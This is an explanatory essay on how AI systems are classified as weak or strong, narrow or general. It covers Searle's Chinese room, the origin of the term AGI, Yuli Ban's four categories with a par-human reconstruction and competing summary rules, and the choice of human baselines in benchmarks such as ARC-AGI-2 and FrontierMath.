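# Weak and Strong, Narrow and General AI: Defining Levels of AI by Comparison with Human Performance

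## What weak, strong, narrow and general meant before they were combined

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people use their intelligence for. These machines differ enormously in what they can do, and one way to sort them is to compare them with people. In the writer Yuli Ban's scheme, a system is narrow if it works in one field of tasks, such as board games or translation, and general if it works across the wide range of tasks that people can do or learn to do. It is weak if it performs worse than people at those tasks, and strong if it performs about as well or better. This gives four categories: weak narrow, strong narrow, weak general and strong general AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in practically every domain, ranks above all four.

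"Weak" and "strong" came from the philosophy of mind, where they did not refer to how well a machine performs. People who wanted to describe the range of tasks a machine can do introduced "narrow" and "general". Later writers often used the two pairs interchangeably, so "strong AI" may mean unrelated things in different texts.

### Strong and weak as claims about minds

The philosopher John Searle drew the older distinction, between weak and strong AI, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, one that psychologists can use to state hypotheses precisely and test them. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them too. Searle had no objection to weak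 AI and directed his article against strong AI.

In this vocabulary, then, "strong AI" is the name of a thesis, which one can hold or reject. It isn't a kind of machine.

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people who are asked answer "no". Schank's program did too, because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took such answers as evidence that the program understood the stories.

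To show that they were wrong, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions, and they call the symbols he hands back "answers". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running Schank's program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

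One reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A defender can insist that the man now contains a second system that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands English. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the second system is that the man produces the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough.

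Both sides of that argument grant that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The room's performance is par-human (roughly as good as that of the people in the comparison) by stipulation, yet Searle still rejects strong AI. Poorer performance wouldn't change his verdict, since he wrote that the same arguments apply to ELIZA and SHRDLU, two early programs that responded to typed English, and to any other computer simulation of human mental phenomena. He also allowed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well and German even less, and he put his adding machine at zero, though it presumably added better than he did. Good performance doesn't require understanding or follow from it, so "strong" and "weak" in Searle's sense can't serve as levels of performance.

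### Narrow never meant poor

The word "narrow" instead describes the range of things a system can do. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an influential account of it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote his definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*: narrow AI performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". Kurzweil added that such systems are often much faster than people and can handle thousands of variables at once.

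By that wording, a system must perform its task well to count as narrow AI. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil dropped this requirement and referred only to systems that perform particular functions that once required human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the words "particular functions" are what distinguish narrow AI, and that seems right. If good performance were required, a chess program that lost every game wouldn't count as narrow AI, and it's hard to see what else it would be.

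Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, is the standard example of a narrow system. It outplayed humans at chess but couldn't apply that ability to anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give two more examples of how little such abilities transfer. A self-driving car can't submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera, and the cleverest chess program can't find its way to city hall. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same observation with examples from outside AI. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators are better at arithmetic.

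"Narrow" sounds like a criticism even when it describes very capable systems, perhaps partly because people raised the standard. As Bostrom noted, mastery of chess was once considered a pinnacle of human intellect, but after machines achieved it, people decided that it wasn't enough. Kurzweil expected AI to become less narrow gradually, as developers combined methods into more intricate designs. He thought applications would cover broader domains and become more flexible until they resembled human thought.

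### Where "AGI" came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, apparently first appeared in a paper about war. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make arms races between rival powers dangerously unstable. He defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. Such systems could be modeled on the brain but didn't have to be, and they didn't have to be "conscious". Gubrud was concerned with whether a machine could replace people in a job, and he did not raise Searle's question.

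Under Gubrud's definition, though, a system has to be broad and also rival the brain. A machine that drew on general knowledge but reasoned badly with it would not meet it. Gubrud also didn't expect AI to stay at the human level for long. Even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would have advantages over people, since it wouldn't tire and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. He thought AI would probably take unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

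Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, spread the term. When asked whether he had invented it, he answered "not quite" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were preparing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", about ways to build AI that would match or exceed people across a broad range of abilities. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, he explained that this title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI as well (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, MIRI, 2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that it lacked the pizazz of a term like "Artificial Life" but took it anyway. He found out only later about Gubrud, whom he met at a conference on AGI in 2009.

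Goertzel's usage suggests that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) didn't have to imply human-level ability. He titled his article on Kurzweil's book *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), and "human-level" would be redundant there if AGI already implied it. In a 2015 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he described AGI as a fairly abstract notion, not inherently tied to any particular characteristics of human beings. He thought researchers mostly discuss human-level AGI because it gives them a more concrete target to evaluate systems against.

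The concrete target largely replaced the abstract notion. A 2025 Google DeepMind statement, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical, describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition again combines breadth with human-level performance, as Gubrud's did.

### How two pairs of words became one ladder

"Strong AI" had meanwhile taken on a second meaning. Kurzweil used it for machine intelligence at or above the human level, and Goertzel's 2007 article lists "Strong AI" and "AGI" next to each other among its keywords. The confusion could easily go unnoticed because the AI systems in use were all narrow and few people believed that any of them had a mind, so "weak" and "narrow" described the same machines. While general systems and thinking systems were both hypothetical, a writer could swap the words and rarely say anything false about an actual machine.

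The double meaning persists in reference material. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes strong AI as "generally analogous" to AGI, and weak AI to narrow AI, but warns that these aren't synonyms because strong AI refers to a conscious mind. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, equates AGI with both strong AI and superintelligence, and defines all three as an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in all relevant or useful domains.

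That is very nearly Bostrom's definition of superintelligence alone. In his 2014 book, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, an intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain that matters. Both breadth and level are in there: a chess program fails the test however well it plays, and so does a broad system that only matches people. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His "however clever" is worth keeping, because Bostrom's sentence doesn't specify which humans the machine has to exceed.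 (Bostrom also wrote of "strong superintelligence", for a system vastly beyond the combined intellect of all humanity. There "strong" really is a level of performance, which Searle's never was.)

Writers who distinguish superintelligence from AGI usually use three levels, with narrow AI at the bottom, AGI at roughly the human level in the middle, and superintelligence at the top. Bostrom described a single system that starts far below people on any reasonable measure of general ability, comes to match them, then matches humanity as a whole, and keeps improving. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that progress follows such a line. Even for someone who wants only a set of labels, three levels are too few.

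Suppose an assistant program will attempt a contract, a diagnosis, a translation or a proof, but does most of them worse than an ordinary person would. Its range is too wide for narrow AI, but it is not capable enough for AGI in the now usual sense, and superintelligence requires even more ability. Yet a system can be both general and mediocre. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling". They also report a distinction by the philosopher Susan Schneider that would make room for such cases. She reserves "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks nobody could tell from a normal human's. In the looser sense, a being can be generally intelligent without matching people if it combines material from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations.

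The lowest level also has a problem, because it includes every narrow system regardless of quality. Deep Blue and a chess program that loses to beginners are both at this level, and the second program would still be there if a developer improved it until it could beat Deep Blue.

Describing that improvement requires a few terms from testing. A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as winning a game or translating a paragraph. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems can be given the same test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on such a test, under stated conditions. Bostrom used the same phrase more loosely, for human ability in general. If the baseline is the record of ordinary club players, Deep Blue scores above it and the program that a beginner can beat scores below it, but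 both are still narrow.

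## The four categories and the rules that define them

Those two chess programs need different labels, but the usual vocabulary gives them the same one. Ban (2017), in *Types of Artificial Intelligence*, created more labels by treating "weak and strong" and "narrow and general" as separate modifiers that combine freely. Most people used the two pairs as names for one distinction, and Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Weak AI (Narrow AI)* and *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) still do. Under that usage, "strong narrow AI" is a contradiction in terms. Ban's piece was a guest post on Future Timeline, a website about future technology where he was a forum member. He thought there had to be a "less-narrow AI", more general than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but not as strong as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

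Loukides and Lorica separated range from performance before Ban did. Their *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, published by O'Reilly in June 2016, described AI along five axes: strength, breadth, training, capabilities and autonomy. They rated Deep Blue, IBM's quiz champion Watson and the Go program AlphaGo very highly on strength but poorly on breadth. AlphaGo, for instance, can't play chess "even on a basic level". Loukides and Lorica treated each axis as a spectrum, whereas Ban kept two of the axes, divided each in half and named the four combinations.

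### Ban's definitions and examples

Weak narrow AI, as Ban describes it, is barely distinguishable from clockwork. His example is a one-dollar pocket calculator, and he adds the small routines that keep an operating system and its applications running. Programmers have to define everything such a system can do, and it gets better at its job only when they go in and change it. Many people would say that a calculator isn't AI at all. Ban blamed the "AI effect", the habit of withdrawing the name from whatever computers can already do, and kept simple computation in the scheme as "very" weak narrow AI. (Google DeepMind's grid of AI levels, as ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* explains it, has the calculator down as "no AI".)

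Strong narrow AI can learn, but only within the field its programmers gave it. Ban put Siri, Cortana and Alexa in this category, along with Watson, some chatbots and the better game-playing programs. He wrote that Siri may recognise the names of your favourite bands, but it can't have a favourite band of its own or write a comic novel, and its limits are easy to find.

Weak general AI can learn a wide range of things, including things nobody programmed it to learn, and may find solutions that baffle trained professionals. Its overall intelligence is still that of some animal, "maybe a worm or even a mouse". Ban expected such a system to be par-human or even superhuman in some respects and sub-human in others. His example was a DeepMind system that used a differentiable neural computer, a neural network joined to a memory it can read and write. He wrote that DeepMind's algorithm had been strong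 narrow AI until a couple of months earlier, because it could learn nearly anything but couldn't retain what it had learned.

This example has little evidence behind it. Ban conceded that DeepMind had yet to demonstrate the network in any meaningful way, and that nobody had really tested weak general AI in public. The category's only example qualified because its developers had added a component, before anyone had seen what the component would let it do.

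Ban had no example of strong general AI. Such a system could learn anything and would be "as intellectually capable as a healthy human being". He thought it would need a body, or at least the experience of having one, because nobody would trust a cook who had never tasted food. He acknowledged that an AI with enough bodies might collect a lifetime of experience in a week. In his account, superintelligence exceeds the abilities of any human being.

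### Cakes and brownies

The border between strong narrow and weak general AI is the hardest to see from outside, and Ban proposed a test for it. In the hypothetical scenario, DeepMind releases a voice assistant that looks like all the others. A user asks it how to bake a cake. The assistant learns from the internet, but rather than returning a particular article, it works out which steps a cake needs and in what order, and writes its own recipe. The user then asks it how to make brownies.

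The assistant is strong narrow AI if it has to relearn everything from the beginning to make brownies, and weak general AI if it applies what it learned about cakes. Ban picked brownies because a person would use the same set of skills for both, though the preparation clearly differs. He deliberately made the test undemanding, in contrast to mastering the Atari game Breakout, then the much harder game Dark Souls, and then climbing Mount Everest.

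A tester can't tell from the recipe alone whether an assistant reused its knowledge of cakes, since one that started over might produce brownies just as good. The tester would have to train two copies of the system on brownies, one from scratch and one that already knows cakes, and compare how much data or practice each needs. If the copy that knows cakes needs at least as much as the other, its knowledge of cakes did not carry over.

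*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a similar criterion, that if the context or task changes a little, people will usually need to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. The two tests differ slightly, because a system that relearns brownies from scratch without help needs no reprogramming but still fails Ban's test.

Loukides and Lorica had given a reason to care more about reuse than about how many things a system can do. A self-driving car could be given bots that discuss where to go, recommend restaurants and play chess with the passengers. The car could then do many things, but in their view no collection of narrow intelligences makes a general one, because general intelligence consists in the integration between abilities. Ban's test checks for a small part of that integration.

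An assistant's ability to move easily between cakes and brownies can't establish breadth, because both belong to baking and the assistant may be unable to do anything outside the kitchen. By any ordinary understanding of a task field, such an assistant would be a narrow system with good transfer inside its field. Ban seems to have recognized this difficulty, since he later added an intermediate category, "artificial expert intelligence", between narrow and general AI.

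### Two rules under one pair of words

In the 2017 post, "weak" and "strong" change meaning depending on whether "narrow" or "general" follows them, so they aren't independent modifiers. Ban describes both weak and strong narrow AI as able to do one thing really well, but only the strong kind can also learn to do it better. Weak and strong general AI both learn, so he distinguishes them by comparing them with a healthy human.

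Under the learning rule, whether a system is weak or strong doesn't depend on how well it performs. A calculator is weak, although it does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person. Siri understands speech less well than a child does but still counts as strong. If a developer improved the program that loses to beginners by hand until it beat the world champion, it would still be weak narrow AI, because it never learned anything. A program that learned from its own games would be strong even if it kept losing to beginners.

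Ban may also have had winning in mind, because the recap at the end of his post lists "victorious game-mastering AI" under strong narrow AI. AlphaGo meets either criterion, since it learned and it won. Deep Blue is harder to classify because it won largely with knowledge that people had put into it. Loukides and Lorica describe it as full of specialised knowledge about chess strategy, with an encyclopedic knowledge of openings.

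The same recap assigns each category a set of techniques: simple computation for weak narrow AI, machine learning for strong narrow AI, and a string of terms that Ban himself calls buzzwords for weak general AI. A rule based on techniques could classify a system differently from both of the other rules. For example, a mouse-level general learner might be built with a method nobody had thought of in 2017, which would not be among the listed techniques.

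Ban also required strong general AI to be able to learn anything and to be as capable as a healthy human, but healthy humans can't learn everything. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) presents a thought experiment in which the reader gives an AI two tasks and it fails both. Its creators reply that it is human-level AI and that most people couldn't do those tasks either. Their reply is reasonable, because a machine that is human-level in the full sense has human limits too, and being able to learn anything would put it above the human level.

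In the recap, Ban also raises the standard without saying so. A strong general system must now solve problems "just as good as, or better than any human" and have sapience. Nobody is as good as the best human at everything, so a machine could match a healthy human and still fall far short of that standard. Requiring sapience also brings back the kind of question Searle was asking, which can't be answered with a score.

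### The par-human reading

The fix is to apply one performance rule to narrow and general systems alike. Weak then means below par-human and strong means par-human or better, whether the comparison covers one task field or the full range of general tasks. No published text appears to define Ban's four categories this way, so this reading is best regarded as a reconstruction, but it has some support. Ban himself used "par-human", "superhuman" and "sub-human" when describing weak general AI, and *Relative ability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, includes "par-human" in a scale of levels. Google DeepMind's grid also applies one set of performance levels to both narrow and general systems, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

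To state it exactly, let T be the set of general tasks and F a task field within T, such as board games. For each task t, let s(t) be the system's score and h(t) the score of the people in the comparison, on the same test, where a higher score is better and h(t) is above zero. The ratio

r(t) = s(t) / h(t)

is 1 when the system does exactly as well as the people. At 2 it scores twice as high, and at 0.5 half as high. Since par-human means *roughly* as good, one could accept a ratio slightly under 1, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if par begins at 1.

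A system is narrow if all the tasks it can attempt lie within a single field F, and general if they extend across T. Reaching a single verdict from many ratios also requires a summary rule, such as taking their average. The four categories are then as follows.

| Category | Tasks the system can attempt | Result of the summary rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak narrow AI | those in F | below par across F | a chess program that loses to beginners |
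| Strong narrow AI | those in F | par or better across F | Deep Blue; a pocket calculator |
| Weak general AI | those across T | below par across T | an assistant that tries everything and does most of it badly |
| Strong general AI | those across T | par or better across T | none when Ban wrote |

A system's range has to be judged before its performance. Suppose an assistant attempts everything, plays chess like a grandmaster and is poor at the rest. If we first looked for a field in which it matches human performance, we would find chess and call the assistant strong narrow AI. Starting with its range would lead us to call it weak general AI, which seems better because that label covers everything the assistant does.

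Most of the changes from Ban's own sorting are among the narrow systems. The calculator moves from weak to strong. Siri probably moves from strong to weak when compared with a competent human assistant, though that is a judgement. DeepMind's network stays in the same category if we assume it is general, which is a generous assumption.

The par-human reading drops learning from the definition, so a system that can never improve may count as strong. Ban had good reason to care whether a system can improve. But T still covers much of this ability, because general tasks include those that people can learn to do. For example, learning an unfamiliar card game in an afternoon is a task that can be scored, and a system that can't learn the game gets a low ratio on it.

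The phrase "weak AGI" doesn't always mean weak general AI. The table of terms in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists "AGI [weak]" as another name for general-purpose AI that performs tasks at the average human level and sometimes exceeds it. Such a system is *strong* general AI in the par-human reading if the comparison is with average people, whereas Ban's weak general AI was as intelligent as a mouse.

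### Ten tasks and five summary rules

The choice of summary rule can substantially change a general system's overall score. Suppose that T contains ten tasks and that a system scores 1.5 times the human level on six of them and 0.4 times on the other four. The mean ratio is (6 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 1.06. The median is 1.5, because the fifth and sixth ratios in ascending order are both 1.5.

| Summary rule | Result | Verdict |
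|---|---|---|
| The mean ratio is at least 1 | 1.06 | strong |
| The median ratio is at least 1 | 1.5 | strong |
| Most tasks reach par | 60% do | strong |
| At least 90% of tasks reach par | 60% do | weak |
| Every task reaches par | four fall short | weak |

The system is the same in every row. One person would call it strong general AI and another would call it weak general AI, even though they may agree on every measurement.

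Writers do use rules as different as these. The general levels in Google DeepMind's grid require a given standard on most tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* preferred to define strong AGI as the ability to do *every* computer task as well as the median human with appropriate training. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a milestone at which AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

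I think most people would agree that the mean is the worst of the five once they see how it rates a calculator. Suppose a calculator is a million times better than people at arithmetic and scores zero on nine other tasks. Its mean ratio is 100,000, and only the earlier question about range keeps it from being classified as strong general AI. A mean lets high scores on some tasks offset low scores on others, which work often doesn't allow. A pilot's superb takeoffs could bring the mean slightly above the normal standard, but they wouldn't make up for landings at 0.4 times that standard.

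The mean of ratios also depends on which score is the denominator. If each ratio instead gives the people's score as a multiple of the system's, it is two thirds on six tasks and 2.5 on the other four, and the mean is 1.4. The same scores therefore put the system 6% ahead on average with the original ratios and people 40% ahead with the inverted ones. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten ratios together and takes the tenth root, gives consistent answers in both directions. For the original ratios it is about 0.88, which is below 1, so the system is weak.

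Medians and majorities avoid these problems, but like the mean, they depend on how the test writers divide the work into tasks. Suppose translation is one of the tasks at 0.4, and the test writers decide to list French and German separately. They also split a second weak task in two, and the system scores 0.4 on each half of both tasks. There are now twelve tasks, six at 1.5 and six at 0.4. The mean and median are both 0.95, and exactly half of the tasks reach par, which isn't a majority. The system has become weak by all three lenient rules, although only the task list has changed.

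The "every task" rule gives the same result when tasks are split, because splitting a failed task leaves at least one failure and splitting a passed one leaves only passes, at least if the split is even. Its drawback is that a system that can never pass one task among thousands will always count as weak. The best rule depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a machine to do a whole job needs it to cope with every essential part, while someone who can choose which tasks to delegate will be happy with a system that is excellent at 60% of them.

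### Would the first strong general AI already be superintelligent?

Ban thought that strong general AI would hardly exist as a separate stage. "By the very nature of digital computing", he wrote, the first strong general AI will also be the first superintelligence. He compared a human with a rock that contains the equivalent of a human brain. The two are equally intelligent, but the human is far better off because the rock has no eyes, mouth or arms with which to act on its intelligence. Ban thought people would be at roughly the same disadvantage next to a human-level AI, because a person has one slow body of flesh while an AI could have millions of bodies of any form.

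The rock does show that equal intellect can come with very unequal power to get things done. That means the extra power is no evidence of extra intellect, and Ban defined superintelligence by intellect. The AI in the argument has as much intellect as a healthy human, both before and after it acquires the bodies.

In 2026 Ban distinguished quantitative from qualitative superintelligence. A quantitative superintelligence thinks at a par-human level, or only a little better, but at superhuman speed. A qualitative superintelligence is an entirely alien kind of mind, which Ban considers the more common conception. The 2017 argument leads at best to the quantitative kind. In his recap, however, Ban promises a superintelligence fundamentally different from the likes of Einstein or Euler, and it isn't obvious that a million ordinary minds working at high speed would fit that description.

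Running a system faster improves its scores much more on some tasks than on others. Suppose a system matches people on every task, with every ratio at 1, and is then made to run a hundred times faster. If a task is scored by the number of invoices checked in a day, the ratio rises to 100. If it is scored by the quality of a poem, and the people in the comparison had all the time they wanted, the ratio may stay at 1. Many tasks fall between these, because more time to think can improve quality, as when an extra year turns a failed proof into a finished one. For the system to qualify as superintelligent, the added speed would have to improve quality enough to exceed the best humans across practically all domains.

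The speed isn't guaranteed either. Ban regards it as inevitable, given how computers work, but Loukides and Lorica saw two possibilities. General intelligence might speed up quickly through parallel hardware, or it might be significantly slower than human thought and hard to accelerate, in which case it "might not be all that interesting". Copies also need hardware. Loukides and Lorica report that AlphaGo, which played only one board game, ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. A million copies of a system that size would need 280 million graphics processors. Later systems may need much less as hardware improves, but "the first" strong general AI is the least likely to run on modest hardware.

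A better case for Ban's conclusion starts from uneven abilities rather than the rock. Under the strictest rule, that every task must reach par, the ten-task system's four weak tasks have to improve by a factor of 2.5, from 0.4 to 1. If the other six improve at the same rate, they'll be at 3.75 times the human level when the system first qualifies. A chart from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, illustrates the same phenomenon. Its caption, which appears in the comments on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, says that the first entirely human-level system is substantially superhuman on most axes. But the ten-task system would only equal people on four tasks, so it wouldn't greatly exceed them in practically all domains, and the equal rate of improvement is an assumption. By the mean rule, the system was already strong at 1.06, and nobody would call it superintelligent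 with four tasks at less than half the human level.

Which humans the AI is compared with matters as much as which rule is used. If strong general AI must be as good as any human at any intellectual feat, as in Ban's recap, then it already equals the best specialist in every field. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* would call such a system superintelligent, or "weak ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for anyone who wants to keep a stronger term in reserve. Ban's claim is then true almost by definition. If the standard is a healthy human, the claim is instead a doubtful prediction.

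*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts systems as superintelligent only if they are more capable than large organisations of humans, a higher bar than outperforming any individual. It treats the step from human-level AGI to superintelligence as a transition and discusses four ways it might happen: scaling AGI up, a change of paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Ban's millions of bodies resemble the collectives if each body has its own mind, but a million copies of an ordinary person amount to a large organisation and wouldn't necessarily be more capable than one. His recap also lists recursive self-improvement as something that superintelligence has and strong general AI lacks, which is hard to reconcile with the two arriving together.

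They might still arrive close together. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* sees no reason why AGI would stall at exactly the human level, and expects developers who tried to stop there to overshoot, because an AGI at or below that level looks from the outside much like a very capable system that isn't one yet. This suggests that the stage could be short and easy to miss. *My AI Opinions* estimates the length of a comparable interval, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may excel in each field. It gives a 25% chance that the interval lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than four years and 75% that it lasts less than ten, reasoning that AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in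 many domains, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. These are one writer's estimates, and although that writer expects a quick change, they leave a 25% chance that it takes a decade or more.

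## Par-human performance: which people, which conditions, how reliably

The denominator of the ratio r(t) = s(t) / h(t) is a human score, but we have not yet specified whose. It could belong to a schoolchild, a surgeon or the best of four hundred volunteers, working for two minutes or two weeks, with or without a search engine. A complete claim that a system is par-human on a task must specify a group of people G, the conditions under which the people and the system work, and how often the system must succeed.

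The ratio also depends on units. Suppose a system answers 98% of questions correctly and people answer 96%. The ratio of correct answers is 1.02, which looks like a tie, but people make twice as many errors. A percentile avoids this problem:

P(t) = (number of people in G who score below the system on t) / (number of people in G)

P depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether we count errors or correct answers. Par-human means that P is near one half. Google DeepMind's grid also uses percentiles. P can't distinguish a system that barely beats the best person in the group from one that is a thousand times better.

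### From strictly infrahuman to optimal

A finer scale comes from Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles whose text is now on LessWrong. The scale was meant for arguments about AI safety and compares an AI with its own programmers or operators, one field at a time. Most of its examples come from computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing that the people can't | chess programs in 1966, against a master |
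| Infrahuman | clearly weaker, but capable of a surprising move | chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | wins some and loses some; better at some things, worse at others | chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | as good as exceptionally competent people | chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice no longer improves its play | chess programs around 2016 |
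| Strongly superhuman | far beyond people, who may not understand how it wins | the first signs in Go programs, against masters in 2017 |
| Optimal | nobody could do better | checkers programs in 2007 |

The date for "efficient" refers to contests in which teams of people and programs played against programs alone. Around 2016 the mixed teams were starting to lose, so the people no longer added anything.

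The table compares the programs of 1966 and 1986 with a master, but the home computer of 1991 with a strong amateur. Against a master, the home computer would presumably have been infrahuman, so the label "par-human" depends on an easily missed choice of opponent, even in a scale built to make the term precise.

The levels don't always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, and two perfect players always draw. A program that plays perfectly is therefore optimal but not superhuman, because it can't beat a person who knows the game. In a more complex game, a program might win every match against the masters and still occasionally make a move that a watching master can see is wrong. That program is superhuman, perhaps strongly so, but not efficient, because it would play better with the master's advice.

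The levels measure different things. "Superhuman" describes a system's results against people, "efficient" describes whether people can still help it, and "optimal" describes how close it comes to perfect play. A system that always beats people may therefore still make mistakes that they can notice.

### Which people

ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the reference group matters. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge.

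When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it listed two human scores. The average test-taker got 60%, while the "human panel" got 100% because at least two people had solved each task. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, so whether it outperformed humans depends on which of the two scores is the baseline.

The human average depends on which puzzles are counted and how the results are grouped. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and solved 62% of them. On the puzzles included in the benchmark, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. Gemini's score exceeds all of these figures, but a system that scored 70% would beat the average person by the first two and fall short by the third.

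The panel's 100% is partly a result of how the organisers selected the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that they excluded any task that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel was certain to get a perfect score on the rest.

It also takes less talent to produce such a score than one might think. Suppose ten people attempt a task and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

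1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998

so a panel of average people would meet the standard on nearly every task. If each person had only a 30% chance, the panel would still succeed 85% of the time. Its advantage comes largely from the number of tries. The AI gets two attempts per task, and ten people with two attempts each get twenty. Nor does the panel have to decide which of its members is right, since one correct answer counts however many wrong ones surround it. A real committee would have to choose.

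Human scores of 98% and 98.8% on ARC-AGI-1, an older version of the benchmark, measure different things. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions two people who tested its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, which shows what one very capable person can do. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the tasks in the public sets were solved by at least one of the about ten online participants assigned to each, so its figure measures what a group can do between them.

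The ambiguity remains even when the comparison is with experts instead of the public. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition among about forty exceptional mathematics students and specialists. They worked in eight teams and had four and a half hours to tackle 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on the benchmark, solved 22%.

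None of the teams had a specialist in all four advanced subjects, so 19% probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The 35% figure allows eight attempts at each question, one per team. Epoch AI, a research organisation, then adjusted the results for the difference in difficulty between the competition problems and the full benchmark, which raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. The adjustment is doubtful, as Epoch AI admits, because it would also put o4-mini at 37%, although its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. A single competition therefore produced four estimates of "the human level", ranging from 19% to 52%.

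### How people become a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores, so readers often cannot tell whether a small gap between a system and people is noise.

Where a human baseline exists, usually only a few people have attempted each task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hired people to attempt HCAST, its suite of 189 tasks in software and related fields. According to *Think Fast* (2026), 140 skilled people made 563 attempts, or about three per task. If nobody completed a task, METR used the task creator's forecast of how long it would take.

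The estimated length of a task also depends on how one combines people's attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow people than the ordinary mean does. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary mean would lengthen its estimates by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, since people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the estimates further.

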